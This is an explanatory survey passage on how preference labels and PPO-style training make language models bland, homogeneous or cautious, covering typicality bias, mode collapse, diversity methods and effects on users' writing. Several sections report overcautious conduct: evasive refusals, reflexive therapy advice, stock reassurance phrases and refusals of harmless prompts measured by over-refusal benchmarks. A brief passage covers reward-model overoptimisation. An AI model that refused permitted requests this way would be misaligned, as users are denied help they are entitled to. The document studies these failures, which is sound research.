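If labellers slightly prefer familiar or cautious replies, the reward model learns that preference, and PPO may simply amplify it. Researchers have tested this explanation for bland responses by measuring the preference in the labels, and by changing the labels or rewards to see whether the model changes too.

### A preference for familiar text

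Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give the name typicality bias to labellers' preference for familiar text. They cite psychological research in which people like what they have met before and judge easily read text to be truer and better. Their model splits the reward into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here r_true is how well the response does its task, and its log-probability under a base model without fine-tuning measures how typical it is. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

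To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating, and checked whether people rated the more typical response as more helpful. With two base models, α was 0.57 and 0.65, with a standard error of about 0.07. A response that is one standard deviation more typical than the other gets the higher helpfulness rating about 59 per cent of the time.

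A 59 to 41 preference is small, but training amplifies it. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the more typical response over the less typical one by about 33.

Zhang and colleagues also derive that, among equally useful responses, the optimal policy raises each base-model probability to the power 1 + α/β. Using α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 would give a power of 6.7, which is far too high because they estimated α from the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole response. Correcting for this gives a power of about 1.03 for responses of 200 tokens. The effect is in the same direction, and the factor of 33 already accounts for the difference.

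Pairs matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. A base model may assign higher probability to clear, well-organised text, and a labeller who prefers such text is not biased. The estimate of α may therefore partly reflect real differences in quality.

In a second check, *Verbalized Sampling* compares five base models' probabilities with the labels in four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability 52 to 62 per cent of the time. Agreement was weakest, at 52 to 56 per cent, on human comparisons of summaries. Kirk and colleagues also trained their reward model on human comparisons of summaries, and PPO removed most of the variety among summaries of the same post. Severe narrowing therefore does not seem to require raters to strongly prefer typical text, since the objective amplifies any consistent preference.

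Replacing human labellers with a model may not remove the bias. *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 article in the Interconnects newsletter, explains that in most popular open datasets a model such as GPT-4 chose the preferred replies, and that GPT-4 favours long replies and replies in its own style. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that AI judges favour text from their own model family. Adjusting for how predictable the text is to the judge reduces that effect by 61 per cent, though the paper leaves open whether predictability causes the preference. Collecting more labels would not help either, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same preferences.

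### Asking for several answers at once

When Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, it gave the same joke each time, about a coffee that goes to the police because it got mugged. They argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but a model asked for several gives the most typical set, which is varied. Their training-free method, Verbalized Sampling, therefore asks the model for five responses and the probability of each.

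They tested it on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. The table gives average embedding diversity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Quality scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by about one point out of 100 for poems and three for stories. Human raters also found the responses more varied, and their average variety rating for stories rose from 2.74 to 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

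Asking for a plain list accounts for about 60 per cent of Verbalized Sampling's improvement in stories and nearly 90 per cent in jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise finds that Verbalized Sampling does about as well as asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes worse.

The method shows that a model can keep considerable variety that it rarely displays when asked for one response. It is weaker evidence of what caused the narrowing, because a model narrowed by the clip or by the objective might also write a varied list on request. The HelpSteer measurement is therefore better evidence for typicality bias than the prompt's success is.

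### Hedging in InstructGPT

Caution is linked more directly to the labels, because developers told labellers what to reward. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3, which lacked InstructGPT's additional training, answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed factors such as the pumpkin's material, and only then added that the pumpkin might break.

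When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT hedged, although Ouyang and colleagues think the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect the model hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about what one does not know. Labellers may then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned to do the same. This is an informed guess, since OpenAI did not train a second model with different instructions for labellers.

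Without that instruction, labellers might have pushed the model the other way. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that people are more likely to believe a statement made with confidence. People can also reward liveliness. On Chatbot Arena, users vote between two models' replies, and Interconnects attributes the Llama 3 chat models' high ranking there to their more fun personality.

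### From a small gap to a fixed habit

An invented example shows what PPO does with a slight preference for caution. Suppose the SFT model has only two replies to the pumpkin question, a cautious one that begins "It depends on many factors" and a vivid one that begins "The pumpkin explodes into wet orange shrapnel", and gives each half the time. The reward model scores them 0.6 and 0.4, which corresponds to a prediction that 55 per cent of labellers will prefer the cautious reply.

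The average reward is 0.5, so the cautious reply has an advantage of 0.1 and the vivid one −0.1. In the first round, PPO can raise the probability of the cautious opening from 0.50 to 0.60 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. The probability of the vivid opening then falls to 0.40, which is also its clipping limit. Programs that normalize advantages would make equally strong updates if the reward gap were ten times smaller.

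If the probability of the cautious reply rises as fast as the clip allows, it reaches 86 per cent after three rounds. In the fourth round, the clip's upper limit would be above 100 per cent, so the clip no longer limits the increase.

With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, the KL penalty offsets less than 0.04 of the 0.2-point gap when the split is 86 to 14. The penalty and the gap balance only when the vivid reply appears about once in 22,000 attempts. A real run would probably stop well before then, but the vivid reply could still be rare.

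If 55 per cent of labellers had preferred the vivid reply, the same steps would have made the cautious one equally rare, so the clip favours neither reply in this example. It would matter more if the vivid reply had started out rare, because the clip most slows the rise in probability of rare replies, even when labellers prefer them.

### Evasive replies in Anthropic's first assistants

Anthropic saw a stronger form of the problem when it used PPO to train an assistant to be helpful and harmless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many early models gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they told users who expressed the slightest displeasure to seek therapy.

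Anthropic attributes the evasive replies to the way it collected the labels. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the *more* harmful one in each pair. The labels therefore identified what to avoid but gave little information about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. "I can't answer that" was easy to learn and scored well. The policy's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range in the labelled data, while its helpfulness scores still had room to rise.

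The KL penalty probably did not cause the problem. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. The paper suggests that the penalty may have been unnecessary. Anthropic kept using PPO and partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that called for helpfulness.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) then tried to train an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. A helpful model wrote replies to harmful requests, criticised them according to written principles and revised them. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the revisions. Next, an AI model compared pairs of replies, applying one of 16 principles each time. Its choices replaced the human labels for harmlessness, but the human labels for helpfulness stayed in the data.

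The reinforcement-learning settings were the same as before, yet Bai and colleagues describe the new assistant as "virtually never evasive". PPO can therefore produce an assistant that engages with difficult questions. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the labels, because the new assistant started reinforcement learning from the model trained on revisions, while the older assistants started from a pretrained model.

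Too much training gave some models a new stock phrase, "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which they used in reply to most provocative prompts, including a question about white supremacy. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction. They also found that the AI labeller became overconfident when it reasoned before choosing, so they limited its stated confidence to between 40 and 60 per cent. A reward model that fits a 60 per cent preference scores the two replies about 0.4 points apart, compared with 4.6 points for a 99 per cent preference, so the limit reduces the reward a policy can gain by using the favoured phrasing.

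The instructions to raters also affected the test results. For the earlier assistant, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless reply. In the new tests, it asked them to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The earlier assistant's lead in harmlessness over a model trained only to be helpful was much smaller in these tests. Anthropic had also changed its supplier of crowdworkers, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

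### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

Interconnects describes ordinary refusal training as preferring a refusal over an answer when a request is harmful. For harmless requests that look dangerous, developers can label the answer as preferred instead.

OpenAI went further with GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) point out that a choice between answering and refusing depends too much on how a user words a request. When a question about igniting a firework compound sounded neutral, o3 gave full technical details, but it refused a differently worded request for the same information.

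Their replacement multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here s measures whether the response is safe, and h measures how helpful it is. Suppose a complete set of dangerous instructions has a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might have a safety of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A safe reply that explains the general principles and suggests a legitimate alternative might earn 0.6. If the reward were instead based on correctly refusing, the bare refusal would get the highest possible score.

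Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with the new training was safer on requests that could have a good or a bad purpose, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies were also substantially more helpful. The new training changed both the example answers and the reward but nothing else, so a different reinforcement-learning algorithm cannot explain the result.

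The new method makes a model's answers bolder only on some questions. On the neutrally worded firework question, GPT-5 left out the figures that o3 had supplied and gave safety standards and a checklist for suppliers instead.

### Measuring needless refusal

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of their tests was OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones.

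| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation. Qwen 2.5 did well on both, so a model can resist harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Single words seemed to trigger some refusals. For example, a Llama model refused to respond to a user who said only that they were proud to be Jewish.

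Al Hasan and Biswas also found that refusal behavior changed little from one generation of a model family to the next, and concluded that training objectives after pretraining shape this behavior more than architecture does. This is plausible, but the families also differ in their pretraining data, and the study did not vary the objective.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) generates new prompts that models cannot have seen in training. It finds that safer models tend to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99 per cent on safety but complied with only 78 to 84 per cent of harmless prompts. Qwen's reputation for rarely refusing may therefore not extend to its newer models, although the two studies used different prompts. Harmless prompts about hatred and political history drew the most refusals.

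In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), 72 models gave commands to a simulated care robot. On average, they refused 11.9 per cent of harmless instructions, and the refusal rate had no clear relation to the rate of safety violations. Within model families, however, the more conservative versions tended to refuse more. A developer adjusting a single model may therefore face a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, even if it does not appear in comparisons between developers.

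Counting refusals misses other kinds of caution. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 18 leading models biological research prompts, and nine often complied only partially with requests that could serve a good or bad purpose. The paper attributes differences between providers more to how users access a model than to the model itself. Some of the refusals users see may therefore have nothing to do with PPO or any other training method.

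### Paying for variety

If the rewards cause the narrowing, different rewards should reverse it. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed which responses DPO learns from. In their setup, ordinary DPO trains the model to favor the highest-scoring response to a prompt over the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, trains it to favor the most unusual of the responses scoring near the top over the most common of those near the bottom. For example, if a story about a frog prince scores 0.90 and one about a frog who inspects wells scores 0.85, DPO would train the model towards the prince story, while DivPO could train it towards the inspector story.

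In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model invented people, giving each a first name, a city of birth and a job in JSON format. The variety score is the number of different values divided by the number of correctly formatted outputs, averaged over the three attributes. Online training uses new responses that the model generates during training.

| Training | Variety | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
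| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The small fall under ordinary DPO may be an artefact of set size, because the trained model produced more than twice as many usable outputs, and repeats become more common as a set grows. Set size cannot account for the larger fall under online DPO, because the model produced fewer different values in total.

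In story writing, greater variety came with lower quality scores. The trained models generated keywords, and the original Llama model used them to write one-paragraph stories. Compared with DPO, a moderate setting of DivPO increased the number of different words by 15 per cent and lowered the quality score by 2 per cent. The most permissive setting increased the number of different words by 30 per cent and lowered the score by 7 per cent. The scores came from a reward model, so if it favours familiar text as labellers do, they may overstate the loss of quality.

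*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that includes variety directly in the reward. DARLING uses a classifier to decide which responses to a prompt say essentially the same thing, then multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it. Suppose a model writes eight stories about a frog. Six are about princes and each score 0.9 for quality, while the other two are unlike any of the rest and each score 0.7. Each prince story differs from two of the other seven, so its reward falls to about 0.26. The two unusual stories differ from all seven others, so their reward stays at 0.7.

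Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama models on 10,000 user prompts and used ordinary GRPO as the main comparison. The table shows the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Training | Distinct answers, 8B | Wins, 8B | Distinct answers, 70B | Wins, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
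| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING gave more variety than GRPO and also won more comparisons. Unlike the GRPO baseline, it also did not divide advantages by their standard deviation. DivPO, which Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested on the smaller model, gave 4.34 distinct answers but won only 43.5 per cent of comparisons, fewer than GRPO.

Online DPO removed most of the variety even though DPO has no clip, so a model can become narrow without one. The clip is also not enough on its own to make a model narrow, because DARLING preserved or increased variety while keeping GRPO's clip. None of these experiments varied the clip, so they don't show how much it adds to the loss of variety when PPO maximises an ordinary reward. A reward like DARLING's might also be harder to use in PPO with a value model, because a story's reward depends on what the other stories in the group are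 about, and a value model given one story at a time lacks that information.

### When caution and consistency are useful

Labellers are sometimes right to prefer safe and familiar replies. In 85 per cent of comparisons, they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3. On tasks that required the model to use only the supplied text, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers contained invented information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's. A hedged answer about a pumpkin serves a reader better than one claiming that the pumpkin is magnetic. Bai and colleagues, who set out to eliminate evasive replies, acknowledge in a footnote that evasion could be a virtue in some contexts.

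Developers often need consistency as well. The untrained Llama model invented varied people, but more than half of its outputs were in the wrong format, so a program could not have used them. DivPO fixed the format while increasing the variety of names and jobs, which suggests that developers can make outputs consistent in one respect while keeping them varied in another.

Variety can also make answers less useful. In one DARLING example, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Amazon" in all four attempts. After DARLING training, it recommended three different shops in four attempts and explained its choice at length each time.

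## Observation of released models and of the people who use them

Much of the popular case against RLHF comes from people using released models, not from training experiments. In November 2022, janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post that helped popularise the term "mode collapse" for language models. Its original title ended with "due to RLHF". The post compared text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, with davinci, an earlier model without that training.

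When janus asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no one answer, even at a sampling temperature of 1. It often gave a single token a probability above 99 per cent. When janus asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, the model strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the answers became incoherent. When janus rewrote the start of the answer about bugs, the model usually returned to the same conclusion, once word for word.

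Eleven days later, in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus had spent months telling dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected. OpenAI then published a list of its models, which a commenter summarised. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that labellers had given the top rating. It trained the next model, text-davinci-003, with PPO.

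The correction doesn't entirely rule out RLHF as a cause. According to another commenter, an OpenAI researcher said the model-written answers came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, fine-tuning may have copied their tendencies. Janus still believed that RLHF could cause collapse, and cited two models that OpenAI had trained too long on a reward model. One wrote its summaries from a single template, spelling mistakes included. The other, rewarded for positive sentiment, ended its stories with a wedding party. Both were extremely overoptimised, so they provide little evidence about ordinary released models.

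In March 2023, a second post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested the PPO-trained text-davinci-003. The preference for 97 did not recur, and across four prompts the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. A commenter disagreed, saying that text-davinci-003 kept writing greeting-card verse while text-davinci-002 readily varied its subjects and forms. The commenter added that entropy per token can stay high even if every story ends in a wedding party. The post relied on a few prompts and the commenter on personal experience, so neither had systematic evidence.

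The original misreading continued after it was corrected. *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, which appeared a year and a half later, cites janus's post as evidence that mode collapse persisted in GPT-3 models trained with PPO. The essay *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* describes RLHF as "deliberately making the model boring & uncreative".

Anyone who studies a released model from outside can make the same mistake as janus. Repeated sampling can show that a model's answers are alike, but not which training step made them so. Companies change the data, the objective and the algorithm together, and they seldom publish the details.

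### Repeated jokes and similar customers

ChatGPT is a more relevant case, because OpenAI did train it with PPO. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked it for a joke a thousand times in ten different wordings, starting a new conversation each time. It told 1,008 jokes. About 90 per cent were versions of the same 25, and four jokes made up 502. The most common, told 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. At these rates, someone who asked for a joke in three separate conversations would have an 87 per cent chance of hearing at least one of the top four.

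All 25 jokes were already on the internet, so a model without RLHF might also favour them. Jentzsch and Kersting had no such model to compare, so their study can't show how much PPO narrowed ChatGPT's range of jokes. ChatGPT could also produce new jokes when the request named a topic. It answered a request about machine learning with a joke about a neural network that went to therapy because it suffered from overfitting.

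*Creativity Has Left the Chat* compares the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the chat version, which Meta trained with PPO. Each model invented 100 customers and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch.

| Property of the 100 customers | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality types, out of 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Ages | under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35 |
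| Gender | about 80% male | almost all female |
| Sentiment of reviews, from −1 to 1 | −0.75 to 0.97 | almost all close to 1 |
| Clusters of similar review sentences | 14 | 6 |

The chat model's customers were alike, and their reviews were formulaic. Many reviews called the model a game changer or began with "As a busy professional".

In another test, each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The average similarity between two continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model. This score depends on shared words, so it is stronger evidence of narrower wording than of narrower content. When the models continued a sentence about a company's chief executive, the average entropy over the five most likely tokens was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model.

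The paper attributes these differences to RLHF, but Meta also used supervised fine-tuning on the chat model. Separating the effects of the two requires comparing copies of a model from each stage, as Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues did.

### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four versions trained from it. Three were successive stages of Tülu 3, taken after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with PPO. The fourth was Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta trained without PPO, using SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, which selects the best of several answers for further training.

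In one test, each model picked random whole numbers from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base model spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. All four trained versions favoured 7 much more strongly. Of these, the SFT version was the least skewed and Llama Instruct the most, answering 7 most of the time. A model can therefore become very predictable without PPO.

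West and Potts also asked for ten numbers at once. A random process would produce ten different numbers only about once in 650 attempts, and would most often produce three repeats. The base model also most often produced three repeats, while all the trained versions most often produced none. The trained versions' sequences were evenly spread, which is how people often imagine randomness.

Predictability is a disadvantage in games such as rock paper scissors. West and Potts let the opponent see the model's probabilities and play the best reply to its most likely move. In their version of hide and seek, the model chose a hiding place and the opponent searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for models with 70 billion parameters.

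| Version | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 after PPO | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Nearly all of Tülu's decline came from SFT and DPO. The PPO stage changed the scores by at most 3.4 points in this table and lowered them by about 5 points in the 8-billion-parameter versions. However, Tülu's PPO stage used verifiable rewards, so the result is only weak evidence about PPO with a learned reward model.

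In a small poetry contest, the 70-billion-parameter base model, the final Tülu model and Llama Instruct wrote four-line poems on four everyday subjects. Crowdworkers compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. They judged a poem by the base model the most original on every subject, but never the most pleasant. Its winning coffee poem began "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one of Llama Instruct's began "In brewed aroma delight takes flight".

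The crowdworkers' overall preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. These figures are rough because there were only five poems per model for each subject. They are consistent with typicality bias, though, and a reward model trained on such preferences would be unlikely to learn to reward originality.

### How the chat format reduces variety

Chat software usually wraps a user's request in a template, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested the template's effect by giving five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without it, across nine tasks. Responses were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The table shows embedding diversity on WritingPrompts.

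| Model | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT only | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Each model had the same weights in both conditions, so it could still produce the extra variety. Yun and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches a model to associate the template with a narrow kind of answer. Even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced variety. The Tülu model lost about as much variety as Llama, although it was trained with neither DPO nor reinforcement learning, so the effect does not require PPO.

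In a separate test with a smaller Llama model, Yun and colleagues found that asking for creativity inside the template raised the diversity of stories only from 0.33 to 0.34, while removing the template raised it to 0.48.

Removing the template also made answers worse. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a template, and its score on grade-school math fell from 39 to 24 per cent when they then prompted it without the template. Another copy, fine-tuned without a template, scored 44 per cent. This copy also wrote more varied WritingPrompts stories than the model with the template, scoring 0.53 against 0.42 for variety, though the gain was much smaller on two other story tasks. The drop in math therefore probably came from the mismatch between training and use, not from the greater variety.

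Comparisons between base and chat models often change the template as well as the training. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, only the customer test used a chat template, so the template may explain part of the difference there. It can't explain the difference in the Grace Hopper continuations. West and Potts used each model's own format, so the template may have affected their results too.

### Similar answers from different companies

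*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examines whether different models also resemble one another. It uses Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests from real users, and reports strong similarity both among responses from the same model and between responses from different models. In its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters.

Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what each response in this example compared time to, and the labels contradicted the description of two clusters, as did their other analyses. *Artificial Hivemind* had also used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, which was too lenient. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter baseline, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, although *Artificial Hivemind*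 had concluded that the problem needed solutions in training.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) also found narrow answers. It tested leading models in two domains where questions have many valid answers, and the models often returned to a few standard ones.

If models from different companies do tend to give the same answers, clipping alone is unlikely to be the cause, because it doesn't determine which answers earn the highest reward. More plausible causes are similar pretraining text, similar preference labels and training on one another's outputs.

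### Effects on users' writing and knowledge

People who use language models as editors may start to write more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied more than 880,000 texts for *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. They first measured how much writing complexity varied each month in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, this variation declined over time in all three.

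The paper and Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary, also describe a sharp drop at the time of ChatGPT's release. The drop was statistically significant only in the local news articles. Variation among the abstracts was already falling before the release, so these trends are weak evidence that language models caused the change.

An experiment by Sourati and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rephrase or correct the grammar of 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The variation in complexity fell in 11 of the 12 main comparisons, in one case by half, while the meaning stayed nearly the same. In other texts, rewriting made software less accurate at guessing authors' traits, such as age or political affiliation. The experiment didn't compare the models with human editors, who might also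 make texts more uniform.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) studied the range of facts and opinions that models offer. They asked 27 models about each of 155 topics in 200 different ways, split the responses into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. Their score is the exponential of the entropy, an effective number of different claims. Two claims that appear equally often score 2, while a split of 90 to 10 scores about 1.4.

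GPT-5 had the highest average score of any model, at 2,621. The top web pages from a Google search scored 3,110, which is 18.7 per cent higher. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 per cent less varied than the search results, but the averages make it about 16 per cent less varied. Wright and colleagues regard the search baseline as modest because it used at most 40 pages per topic.

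Diversity rose between late 2022 and 2025 in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Newer chat models are therefore not necessarily less diverse. The study doesn't show why diversity rose, because developers changed much more than the reinforcement-learning stage between releases. Giving models retrieved web pages also raised their diversity scores substantially, while larger models scored lower than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues did not check whether the models' claims were true, so some of the variety may be errors.

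*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. Different users' work was slightly more alike in meaning when they used AI, even though individual creativity can improve. A conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations and finds that publication bias does not explain it. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen set of work made with AI would be more uniform than a set made without it about 59 per cent of the time. The conference paper argues that this small effect could still matter because so many people use similar systems.
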